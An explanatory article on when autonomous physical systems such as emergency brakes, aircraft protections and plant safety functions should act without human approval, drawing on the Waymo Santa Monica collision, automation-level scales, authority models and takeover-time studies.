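# Autonomous physical systems in time-critical situations

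## What these systems are and what makes a situation time-critical

An autonomous physical system combines sensors, computing and actuators (brakes, valves, switches, motors) to act on the physical world without a person approving each action. Examples include automatic emergency brakes in cars, implanted defibrillators, systems that protect power lines, and systems that navies use against missiles. Many exist because some dangers develop about as fast as a person can respond, or faster.

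### A car brakes for a child

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was passing a queue of stopped cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue and hurried into the road from behind a large SUV. The taxi, which was empty and travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but struck her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries. These facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board.

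Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at contact below 6 mph and estimates, from a model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If both braked at 0.8 g, a hard stop on a dry road, braking about a quarter of a second sooner would explain the difference. The NTSB's account gives no impact speed, so the comparison relies on Waymo's figures.

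Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the software gets from a glimpse of a child to a brake command:

- **Sensing.** Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the street.
- **Interpretation.** A neural network called the sensor fusion encoder merges the three streams and picks out objects. A separate network, built for slower reasoning about rare scenes, handles such things as a burning vehicle ahead.
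- **Decision.** Another component predicts what other road users will do and generates a trajectory, the path the car is to follow.
- **Check.** A separate onboard layer verifies that trajectory.
- **Actuation.** An electronic command becomes braking force.

Speed is one reason for having a separate sensor fusion encoder. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car. Waymo (2026) describes the validation layer as AI-based too, so it adds a second check by broadly similar software but does not prove that the trajectory is safe.

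No person took part in any of this. After the collision, a Waymo remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

### Fixed rules and learned models

A much simpler system can also brake a car. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) gives a complete decision rule. Radar measures the distance to an object, *r*, and the closing speed, *v*, and the time to collision is TTC = *r* / *v*. The rule subtracts one second from TTC and sends a brake command when three conditions hold together: the result is below 2.5 seconds, the object is between 3 and 25 metres away, and a camera measurement of the same spot passes a set threshold. If an object is 20 metres ahead and the closing speed is 10 metres per second, TTC is 2 seconds and the result is 1 second, so the car brakes if the camera measurement passes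 its threshold. An engineer can work out in advance what the rule will do for any set of readings.

Many engineers would not call that autonomy. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Hager, Rus and colleagues, 2015) uses "automation" for processes whose rules people fix in advance, and "autonomy" for systems that pursue a goal in situations nobody could list in full. By this definition, a relay that opens a circuit when the current exceeds a set value is automation. So are airbags and fire alarms, which acted without human control long before anyone spoke of autonomous systems, according to *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the German research institute bidt. The entry also quotes a narrower definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, under which an autonomous system can change its own goal or domain of use, so a driverless taxi told where to go would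 not qualify.

The wide definition is more useful for deciding when a machine should act without asking, because an airbag and a driverless taxi both act before anyone can object. They differ in how much people can know beforehand about what they will do. Designers can test a fixed rule against all its inputs, or a representative set of them, but bidt points out that even the developers of a system with learned perception or planning cannot always predict its behaviour.

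Builders often combine the two. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) pairs a learned driving model with a separate emergency brake that works by thresholds, and its simulations show the trade-off in setting a threshold. The designers narrowed the strip of road that the brake monitors to 1.3 metres to prevent *false activations*, in which the system acts when no action is needed, such as braking for things that are not in the way. The narrower strip led to *missed activations*, in which the system fails to act when action is needed. Of the 12 remaining collisions that were the car's fault, six involved obstacles about two metres to the side that entered the strip too late or never. Switching on the emergency brake also increased the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, from 15 to 25, though the simulator does not count those collisions against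 the car.

### The window and the response

A situation is *time-critical* when the response window is about as short as a person's response time, or shorter. The *response window* runs from the first detectable sign of danger to the last moment when acting still helps. The *response time* is how long a person or machine takes to detect the danger, decide what to do, and make the action take effect.

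Time to collision is a common but imperfect proxy for the time available to act. Euro NCAP's *AEB VRU Test Protocol*, written for the European crash-test programme, defines it as the time left before impact if car and pedestrian both keep their present speed. The car cannot calculate this while the pedestrian is hidden, as in the protocol's test where a child runs out from behind an obstruction.

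People on the street take a second or two to respond. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception* (2026) allows a cyclist 0.84 seconds to react and 0.71 seconds to swerve, for a total of 1.55 seconds. It counts a warning to a pedestrian as actionable only if at least 1.87 seconds remain, because a distracted pedestrian needs that long to perceive an alert and begin moving. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives two examples from aviation. A pilot whose engine fails close to the takeoff decision speed has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse it, decide what to do, and begin to stop the aircraft. A pilot who receives an instruction from TCAS, the system that warns of mid-air collisions, should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds.

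| Situation | Response window | Compared with a person's response time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a power grid | Tens of milliseconds | Far shorter | A few cycles of 60 Hz current, at 17 milliseconds each |
| Engine failure late in takeoff | 1–2 seconds | About equal | Inagaki |
| Car closing on an obstacle | Under 3.5 seconds when the brake rule fires | Slightly longer, or shorter if the driver is distracted | *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* |
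| Aircraft on a collision course | 5 seconds to begin the manoeuvre | Enough for a trained pilot | Inagaki |
| Earthquake 100 km away | Under 30 seconds | Enough to take cover, too short to consult anyone | Damaging waves at about 3.5 km per second, less detection time |
| Missile approaching a ship | About 20 to 70 seconds | Enough for one decision, perhaps not for several | First detection at 20 km, speed 1,000 or 300 metres per second |
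| Fault on a spacecraft at Mars | Minutes to hours, depending on the fault | Often shorter, because a report and a reply together take 6 to 44 minutes | Distance divided by the speed of light |

The figures for the grid, the earthquake, the missile and the spacecraft are calculated from typical speeds and distances, so they are accurate only to an order of magnitude. The table includes the spacecraft because response time includes the time a signal takes to travel. A twenty-minute window that would be ample for an engineer beside the machine is too short for one on another planet.

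Machines also take time to respond, and this delay can make them fail. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested learned driving models in a simulator with artificial delay added. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, the models completed at least 91% of their routes. At 200 milliseconds, they completed at most 8% and collided on at least 83%. Performance dropped sharply at around 150 milliseconds, which is much less time than a person needs to react. Nobody can therefore know whether a computer will respond fast enough in place of a person until they have measured its delay on the task.

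The time a machine has to react also depends on what it did before the danger appeared. The Santa Monica crash happened where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. That difference is 17² − 6² = 253 for slowing from 17 mph to 6, and 15² = 225 for stopping completely from 15 mph. On Waymo's figures, a car that began braking at the same spot at 15 mph would have stopped just short of the girl. This is rough arithmetic and doesn't establish what the law required, but it explains why Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) called the case for faster machine reactions "not that simple". It also explains why the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is looking at the moments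 before the emergency. According to Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck*, the agency is examining whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school.

### Ten levels of automation

Work can be divided between a person and a machine in many ways, from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank put these arrangements on a ten-step scale in 1978, and Inagaki reproduces a simplified version. The right-hand column below adds three terms for the person's role. A person *in the loop* approves each action, a person *on the loop* watches and can intervene, and a person *out of the loop* does neither while the system acts.

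| Level | What the computer does | The person's place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one | In the loop |
| **5** | **Carries out its suggestion if the person approves** | **In the loop; the last level at which the person has final authority** |
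| **6** | **Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts** | **On the loop; authority passes to the machine unless the person objects in time** |
| **7** | **Acts, then always informs the person** | **On the loop if someone can still intervene, otherwise out of it** |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Out of the loop |
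| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Out of the loop |

One machine can have several levels of automation at once, because engineers can automate acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting to different degrees. TCAS gathers and analyses data by itself, yet Inagaki places its advice at level 4 because it tells the pilot to climb but cannot move the aircraft. He places the automatic ground-collision system on combat aircraft at level 6 because it warns the pilot to pull up and takes the controls if the pilot does not respond. This is a *machine-initiated takeover*, in which the machine itself decides to take authority from a person.

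Automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car follows much the same pattern. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* describes a system that warns the driver, brakes if the driver has not done so, and adds force if the driver brakes too gently. The driver still keeps some authority, because the system may suppress the braking when the driver steers to avoid the collision, according to the US Department of Transportation. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that these systems are now standard on almost all new light vehicles in the United States, and that there is a proposal to delay stricter performance requirements from 2029 to 2031.

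The distinction between levels 6 and 7 is less clear than it appears in the table, because a person can use a veto only if the time allowed for it exceeds their response time. A level 6 system that allows half a second to object to a braking manoeuvre in effect operates at level 7. A supervisor described as "on the loop" may therefore be unable to intervene when events move quickly.

Car makers use a different scale, from the engineering body SAE International, and the numbers do not correspond. Waymo's taxi is SAE Level 4, which means it does all the driving without human help, but only in certain areas or conditions. These restrictions, which people set in advance, are a system's *operating limits*. A Level 4 car is also expected to manage its own failures by stopping safely. A *safe state* is the condition a system goes to when it cannot continue. A car stops and a reactor shuts down,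 but an aircraft in mid-air has no equivalent. Backups help only if they fail independently. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one fault or shared assumption disables many units or backups together, as could happen in a fleet of cars running identical software.

### Other reasons for removing people

Lack of time is one of several reasons designers remove a person from a decision, and they do not always say which reason led them to do it.

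Communications may be slow, broken or unwise to use. *LAVQA* (2025), a framework for human help to self-driving cars, measured how delay hides danger from the helper. In a right-turn scenario with a delay of 300 milliseconds or more, the display showed risk starting to rise but did not show it crossing the danger threshold before the collision. In war, an enemy can also detect remote-control signals, as bidt mentions.

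A situation may be time-critical because too many things happen at once. If an operator needs ten seconds to judge each incoming missile, a minute is only just enough for six. Inagaki describes three modes of Aegis, the US Navy's ship defence system: fully manual, automatic except that an operator presses the fire button, and fully automatic for cases where an operator may not finish the required actions in time. Overload also makes it harder to call on an automatic aid for help, since a person with enough spare attention to instruct the aid could probably have done the task without it.

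Another reason to automate is to save money. Inagaki uses the term "economic allocation" for giving a task to whichever of person or machine costs less, and he cites simulations of a destroyer's bridge run by three people instead of the usual nine. Machines are also used where the work would endanger an operator or where people cannot go. *Autonomous systems*, from the British engineering magazine Ingenia, gives the insides of aero-engines and nuclear power stations as examples of inaccessible places.

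These reasons often occur together. A warship under attack is short of time and overloaded, and a Mars probe has a slow radio link and nobody on board. One way to separate them is to ask whether the designer would put a person back in control if the response window were ten times longer. For an emergency brake the answer is largely yes, since the driver is already in the seat and the machine takes over only for the last seconds. The Santa Monica taxi braked without consulting anyone in Michigan because it lacked time, but its driver's seat would have been empty even with ten times as long to react, since Waymo's business is carrying passengers without drivers.

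## The theory of when a machine should act without asking

### What a second is worth on the road

A car that has to stop travels some distance before its brakes take hold and some distance after. If the car moves at speed *v*, the driver or machine takes *t* seconds to respond, and the brakes then slow the car at a constant rate *a*, the stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with brakes that slow it at 8 m/s², needs 12 metres to stop once a person or machine applies the brakes. A person who needs 1.5 seconds to respond travels another 21 metres first and stops after about 33. A machine that needs 0.3 seconds stops after about 16. If an obstacle appears 25 metres ahead, the machine stops with 9 metres to spare, while the person has only 4 metres left for braking and hits the obstacle at about 40 km/h. Braking for those 4 metres,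 a third of the full braking distance, reduces the car's speed by only 10 km/h because braking distance is proportional to the square of speed.

Faster reactions prevent a collision only when the obstacle is between 16 and 33 metres away. Beyond 33 metres, both the person and the machine stop in time. Closer than 12 metres, even an instant response can only make the impact gentler.

The formula assumes there is something to brake for. A person spends part of those 1.5 seconds working out whether the object ahead is a child or a plastic bag. A machine that mistakes the bag for a child will brake hard unnecessarily before anyone can object. Deciding whether to let it act without asking therefore requires estimating the probability of such mistakes as well as distances.

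### Warning the driver or braking

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) worked out those probabilities for a simple emergency in which the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind has not reacted. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself.

U and S denote traffic that is actually unsafe or safe, and A and NA denote a driver who is actually braking or not. Quotation marks denote the computer's classification, so P(“U”∣S) is the probability that it classifies a safe situation as unsafe. It checks the driver only after classifying the traffic as unsafe, and it steps in only if it also classifies the driver as not braking. IA means that the driver initiates an action after hearing the warning.

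| True state | What the probability measures | Computer warns | Computer brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, NA | Preventing the accident | (1) P(“U”∣U) × P(“NA”∣NA) × P(IA∣warning) | (4) P(“U”∣U) × P(“NA”∣NA) |
| U, A | Stepping in when the driver is already braking | (2) P(“U”∣U) × P(“NA”∣A) | (5) Same as (2) |
| S, NA | Stepping in when nothing is wrong | (3) P(“U”∣S) × P(“NA”∣NA) | (6) Same as (3) |

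In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, equation 1 (for warning) is equation 4 (for braking) multiplied by the chance that the driver responds to the warning. That chance cannot exceed one, so in the model braking always prevents at least as many accidents as warning. This result follows from how the model is set up and is not evidence about real brakes.

The remaining probabilities are the same for both designs, but the consequences differ. If the driver is already braking, a needless warning is confusing and needless automatic braking feels a little too strong. If nothing is wrong, a false warning reduces the driver's trust, while false braking may cause a rear-end collision. The choice therefore depends on whether the extra accidents that automatic braking prevents outweigh the extra harm from false braking.

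### Putting a price on false activations

Inagaki and Sheridan assign no values to these outcomes, but invented numbers can show how the comparison works. Suppose that in 100 million moments of driving when the driver is not braking, 100 are emergencies. Suppose also that the computer detects 99% of emergencies, mistakes one safe moment in 100,000 for an emergency, and always knows what the driver is doing, and that 70% of drivers heed a warning.

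The computer prevents 99 accidents if it brakes, while drivers avoid 69 if it only warns them. Either way, it also mistakes about 1,000 safe moments for emergencies, so there are about ten false activations for each correct one. This happens because safe moments are a million times more common than emergencies, not because the detector is bad.

Braking thus prevents about 30 more accidents than warning, at the price of 1,000 false activations in place of 1,000 false warnings. It is the better choice only if an accident costs more than about 34 times the extra harm of a false activation compared with a false warning. If *h* is the share of drivers who heed a warning, the general condition is

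cost of an accident ÷ extra harm of a false activation > P(S) × P(“U”∣S) ÷ [P(U) × P(“U”∣U) × (1 − *h*)]

Suppose false warnings do no harm, and false braking does harm only when it causes a crash as bad as the one the system is meant to prevent. Braking is then worthwhile as long as fewer than one false activation in 34 causes such a crash. Whether real cars meet a condition like this depends on their false-activation rates, which only field data can supply.

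The time available affects the threshold through *h*. If drivers have several seconds and 95% of them heed the warning, the threshold rises to about 200. If the warning comes too late for anyone to use, *h* is zero and the threshold falls to about 10. Even less time would not lower it further, because the false activations remain. A better detector makes more difference than a shortage of time. With one false detection in a million safe moments instead of one in 100,000, the original threshold of 34 drops to 3.4.

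Some of the assumptions behind these figures are weak. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the computer's errors about the traffic and its errors about the driver are independent, and one faulty processor could cause both. The calculation also holds the 70% fixed, although drivers who hear ten false warnings for every true one will probably start to ignore them. That would lower *h* and strengthen the case for braking, but only because the warnings had become useless. Assuming perfect knowledge of the driver is safer here, because a car can easily sense whether its brake pedal is pressed. Equation 4 also overstates the machine's benefit, since it counts every correct activation as an accident prevented, and an activation within 12 metres at 50 km/h is too late to prevent one.

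The model is biased against the machine because it assumes that the warning and the braking start at the same moment. A computer that will brake by itself can wait to gather more evidence. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting reduces false detections but leaves a driver less time to respond to a warning. If a short wait cut false detections tenfold, the braking system in the example would make 100 mistakes, compared with 1,000 for the warning system. The stopping distance limits the wait, since at 50 km/h the computer must decide by the time the obstacle is 16 metres away.

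Designers can also combine the two. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, compared three designs for a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead but cannot brake hard enough in an emergency with its ordinary braking:

- an alert that leaves the braking to the driver (level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale)
- an alert followed by automatic braking if the driver does not respond within a set time (level 6)
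- an alert and automatic braking at the same moment, which Inagaki calls level 6.5

Inagaki and two colleagues added level 6.5 to the scale so that a machine with no time to wait would at least notify the person of what it was doing. In computer simulations, the alert-only design led to significantly more accidents than either of the other two designs. The simulated drivers became less vigilant after the cruise control had worked well for a while, so the result depends on how closely this matches the behavior of real drivers.

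### Blocking what a person wants to do

Inagaki and Sheridan also modelled a case in which the computer has to prevent an action, instead of braking for a driver who has done nothing. The driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer has to infer this intention, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and it makes more mistakes about intentions than about whether the driver has pressed the brake. It can then warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver must push harder (soft protection), or ignore the driver's steering for a while (hard protection).

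By the same algebra, hard protection prevents the most accidents. But when the computer mistakes a safe gap for a dangerous one, hard protection stops the driver from changing lanes, which soft protection would still allow. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that engineers can easily make such mistakes rare, partly because engineers prefer false alarms to missed dangers and partly because no single threshold suits drivers of different skill. They suggest letting the driver override the machine, which also fits simulator experiments in which drivers accepted automatic braking more readily than hard protection.

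Aircraft makers disagree about whether pilots should be able to override an aircraft's limits. Aviation Today (1999) contrasted Airbus's hard limits with Boeing's soft ones. As a Boeing pilot nears a limit, warnings sound and the controls become heavier, but the pilot can still exceed the 2.5 g threshold to avoid a mountain. Captain Ron Rogers, an Airbus A320 pilot who worked on aircraft evaluation for the Air Line Pilots Association, argued that pulling more than 3.8 g may damage an aircraft's structure, but hitting the ground would damage it more. A hard limit is right as long as it guards against the worst harm the aircraft faces, and designers have to decide what that is years before the flight.

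### Stopping or continuing a takeoff

The mathematical result is less one-sided when stopping and continuing can both be dangerous. If an engine fails during the takeoff run, the rule is that pilots stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and continue if it is at or above it. V1 depends on the aircraft's weight, runway length and other conditions. At 140 knots, a typical V1 for an airliner, each second of hesitation uses 72 metres of runway. Pilots near V1 have only a second or two to decide. Inagaki, who published the full model in 2000, noted that wrongly rejected takeoffs ended in overruns every year.

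In the model, a sensor raises an engine-failure alert that may be false. The pilot may judge the alert correct, judge it false, or hesitate. A trustful pilot who hesitates assumes that the engine has failed, while a distrustful one assumes that it is working. Wrongly continuing the takeoff forces the crew to dump fuel and make an emergency landing. Wrongly stopping wastes a takeoff, and stopping too late sends the aircraft off the end of the runway. Inagaki compared the expected loss, which is the sum of each outcome's loss weighted by its probability, for each kind of pilot and for an automated system.

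| When the alert comes | Expected loss, lowest first | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Distrustful pilot, trustful pilot, computer | Pilot |
| Near V1, but a pilot who does not hesitate can begin to stop in time | Distrustful pilot does at least as well as trustful pilot; the computer's place varies | Depends on the situation |
| Closer to V1, when only the computer can begin to stop in time | Distrustful pilot does at least as well as trustful pilot; the computer's place varies | Depends on the situation |
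| So close to V1 that neither can | Computer, distrustful pilot, trustful pilot | Computer |

From these orderings, Inagaki proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should hold authority throughout the takeoff. In the last row, neither can begin to stop by V1, so the rule is to continue whether or not the engine has failed. The computer can follow this rule without diagnosing the engine. The pilot can still do worse than the computer by hesitating or by treating the words "engine failure" as a reason to stop.

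That suggests a way to leave the pilot in charge. An "engine failure" message means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it, and the pilot must work out which under pressure. If the display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead, the model's expected losses in the last row would be the same for pilot and computer. In a flight simulator the clearer message helped, but some pilots with full authority still overran the runway.

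Cockpit designers already take part of the decision to abort a takeoff away from pilots by delaying the fire warning, because a pilot who doesn't know about a fire won't try to stop for it. Inagaki describes aircraft in which the fire bell does not sound until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet or until about 25 seconds after V1, the speed above which a pilot should no longer abort.

The proof covers only engine-failure alerts. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, and an aircraft with jammed controls may be unable to fly at any speed. Running off the runway is then the lesser harm, so a computer that always continued the takeoff after V1 would make the wrong choice. The model therefore supports giving the computer authority over one well-defined event, under a rule people agreed on beforehand, but not over takeoffs in general.

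### Who has the last word

Many aviation specialists reject the idea of a computer taking authority from a pilot. Charles Billings gave the classic statement of their position in a NASA report, *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). He argued that the pilot must be in command because the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight and has almost unlimited authority under US regulations. To command, he reasoned, a pilot must be involved and informed, and must be able to monitor the automation, which therefore has to be predictable. Systems with learned planning have trouble being predictable.

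Billings also argued from human ability. People can pick out a signal in noise, reason under uncertainty and cope with failures that no designer foresaw. His examples were the engine that broke apart on a DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989, the cargo door that failed on a Boeing 747 that year, and the fuselage that failed on an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 over Hawaii. He claimed that no computer could handle such variety in real time. That claim was about the computers of 1991 and has to be tested again as computers improve, but the argument from responsibility does not depend on what they can do.

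Inagaki and Sheridan reply to Billings that someone who understands a situation perfectly may still have too little time to act, and that it may be unwise to hold that person responsible merely because they formally had all the authority. Billings gives people authority because they are responsible, but holding them responsible makes little sense where no person could have responded. Inagaki and Sheridan also cite the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to be able to perform all necessary manoeuvres at all times. If that meant a person must always be in control, automatic emergency braking would not be allowed.

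The two sides have different emergencies in mind. The crews in Billings's examples had about 10 to 45 minutes to work out how to fly a damaged aircraft, while Inagaki's pilots have a second or two to apply a rule they already know. Human judgement is most valuable when the problem is new and there is time to think, and neither is true of an engine failure just before V1.

*Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) discusses a Boeing 757 that crashed into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. When the ground-proximity warning sounded, the pilot pulled up and applied full thrust but did not retract the speed brakes, which the crew had extended earlier to descend faster. Inagaki argues that the aircraft should have retracted them automatically, since it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together. Doing so would have supported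 the pilot's attempt to climb, which is much easier to accept than overruling a pilot's decision.

Inagaki proposes more broadly that operators approve such life-saving actions in advance. They keep their authority but exercise it before the emergency, when there is time to think. This works for emergencies that someone can describe beforehand, such as a contradiction between two controls, but does little for unforeseen ones. It is least convincing for ordinary drivers, who may never have learned what they supposedly approved.

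In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett says that people are poor monitors, and that most autonomous systems cannot detect when they have reached their limits and alert someone. A person who stays in command as a monitor therefore has to wait for something to go wrong and then intervene fast enough. University of Illinois' *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* describes a prototype that reverses these roles, with the pilot flying and the automation monitoring and intervening when needed. Billings also wanted automation to monitor pilots, but did not conclude that it should take over from them.

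### The same reasoning in plants and power stations

Engineers in the chemical and nuclear industries decide whether a machine should act without asking by comparing the time available with the time a person needs, and they design the system accordingly. They seldom treat the question as one of final authority.

In process industries such as oil refining and chemicals, the time available is called the *process safety time*. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* explains that this international standard defines it as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the automatic safety function does not act. Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, quotes the related requirement that designers specify how quickly each function must respond to reach a safe state within that time. The response must be fast enough even under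 worst-case conditions, according to EEMUA's glossary entry *Process Safety Time*.

Part of that time may pass before anyone can tell that something is wrong. The trade magazine PTQ (2025) therefore splits it into the time before a measurement reaches the trip point, where the safety function starts, and the time left after that. Only the second part is available for a response.

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, start counting at the alarm and use a simple formula:

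process safety time = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change

They applied it to a distillation column in a para-xylene plant, then checked the results by simulating the plant. In one scenario, the temperature at a compressor's outlet rises from its normal 62°C. The alarm sounds at 80°C, and the compressor's limit is 120°C. If the temperature rose by 8°C a minute (an invented rate), there would be five minutes to act after the alarm.

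Akintoye and Harrow follow an industry guideline that recommends counting an alarm as a layer of protection only if the operator has at least 20 to 30 minutes to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. By that standard, five minutes is too short even for closing a valve. Every scenario they simulated left far less time than the guideline's minimum. The alarms could still sound, but the safety case could not depend on anyone responding to them, so the protection had to be automatic.

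Automatic functions also need a margin. A common rule of thumb is that they should respond within half the process safety time. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) explains the other half as an allowance for ageing, since valves stick and sensors become sluggish as dirt builds up. Over ten years, the rule allows the response time to grow by about 7% a year, compounded. Dearden finds that suspiciously high for well-designed equipment and suggests assuming 2% for valves and sensors on clean duties, and more where fouling is likely. Engineers have to keep testing a machine's response time throughout its life because a function that was fast enough when new may become too slow.

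Nuclear engineers make the same comparison using different terms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took up the question in 1978, when some plants still relied on operators to respond to certain faults. NRC's *Item B-17* gives the example of a reactor coolant leak, after which operators at some plants had to switch the emergency cooling by hand from injecting stored water to recirculating it. How soon they had to do this depended on the size of the pipe break. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) supplied a test for such cases. If the design does not give operators a minimum time to act, engineers cannot rely on them in the safety analysis and must automate the action or redesign the system.

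A scope statement in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec describes these minimum times as margins that the plant's design must provide, and excludes their use for setting the times in procedures or training. They are not estimates of how quickly operators work. The current edition of the standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), also covers how to calculate, validate and track the time limits for manual actions. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance *Early initiation of safety systems* focuses on roughly the first 30 minutes after the need for protective action becomes apparent, and sets expectations for anything operators do in that time.

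Half an hour is about a thousand times longer than the pilot's second or two near V1. But the pilot has rehearsed one decision about one event, while a plant operator may have to work out which of many faults caused a screen full of alarms. A situation in a power station can therefore be time-critical even when the physical action takes seconds. Plant designers can also be cautious because a false shutdown usually leaves the plant in a safe state and costs mainly money. False activations therefore matter less than they do for a braking car.

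Once designers decide that a machine should act, they must still decide how much it should do alone. Inagaki describes a simulation of the response to a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. Operators and automation finished soonest, on average, at level 6, which gives the operator a limited time to veto the machine's action. The operator's mental workload was lowest at level 7, which allows no veto. The best level therefore depends on whether time or the operator's attention is scarcer.

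### Making the window wider

All these methods take the response window as given, but designers often choose its length. A critic could say that designers build a fast or cramped system, discover that people cannot keep up with it, and then present automation as a necessity. Based on the formula for process safety time, they could instead sound the alarm earlier, slow the process down, or move the point of danger further away.

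Earlier detection has worked well in aviation. Inagaki describes a ground-proximity warning system that compares the aircraft's position with a worldwide terrain database. It alerts pilots 40 to 60 seconds before a possible collision with the ground and gives a stronger warning at 20 to 30 seconds. With that much notice, the system can leave the manoeuvre to the pilot. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact, and drivers usually have far less training than airline pilots.

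However, an earlier alarm must be based on weaker evidence, and in some processes it adds little time. In Akintoye and Harrow's column, the pressure is normally 0.6 bar above atmospheric, the alarm sounds at 0.9 and the limit is 5.3. Even an alarm set at the normal pressure, which would sound all the time, would lengthen the window by only 7% if the pressure rose steadily. A stronger vessel would help more, but it would have to withstand 9.7 bar to double the window. For the compressor temperature, though, an alarm at the normal value would lengthen the window by 45%.

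Buffers are also easily used for other purposes. A longer runway could give pilots more time to reject a takeoff, but an airline could use the extra length to fly a heavier aircraft. For some events, such as a short circuit, the time available to respond cannot be extended at all.

On the road, lowering speed helps most because it shortens both parts of the stopping distance. At 30 km/h, a person with a 1.5-second response stops in about 17 metres, nearly the same distance as the machine at 50 km/h. The person who was driving at 50 km/h and hit the obstacle 25 metres ahead at 40 km/h would have stopped in time if they had been driving at 40 km/h. The drawback is that each kilometre takes two minutes at 30 km/h instead of 72 seconds at 50 km/h, a delay that is small near a school but large across a whole road network.

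Even at lower speeds, the machine is sometimes still needed. If a child steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, neither the driver nor the machine can stop in time. At 30 km/h the machine stops the car in about 7 metres, but a driver without the machine reaches the child before starting to brake. To stop within 10 metres unaided, the driver would have to be travelling at less than 20 km/h.

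## Experiments on people who must react, take over or supervise

The calculations so far assume that a driver responds in 1.5 seconds and has a 70% chance of heeding a warning. Experiments can replace such guesses with measurements. Most use driving or flight simulators, where researchers can safely stage the same emergency for every participant. But participants know they are safe, and they expect something to happen because they know they are in an experiment.

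### Taking back the wheel

A car with conditional automation (SAE Level 3) drives itself within its operating limits and signals the driver to take over when it is about to exceed them. Until then, the driver may be watching a video. Researchers call the time from the signal until the car reaches its limits the *time budget*, and the time the driver needs to regain control the *takeover time*.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles for *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that no single takeover time fits every driver and situation. In 520 cases from the research literature, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers, the means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Most drivers typically take about the average time or less, but a few take far longer.

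Even the average takeover time can be too slow. In *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving*, the simulated car travelled at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) behind another car, which changed lanes and revealed a stationary truck. The request to take over came 100 metres, or four seconds, before the truck. With brakes that slow the car at 8 m/s², as in the earlier examples, stopping takes 39 metres, so a driver has to start braking within 2.4 seconds. A driver who took the average 2.72 seconds would hit the truck at about 38 km/h. The participants had to change lanes instead, but the next lane had a car every 50 metres. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) gave drivers seven seconds' notice of a collision ahead. At the same speed, that would leave 5.4 seconds to begin braking, which is twice the average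 takeover time but still too short for the slowest people.

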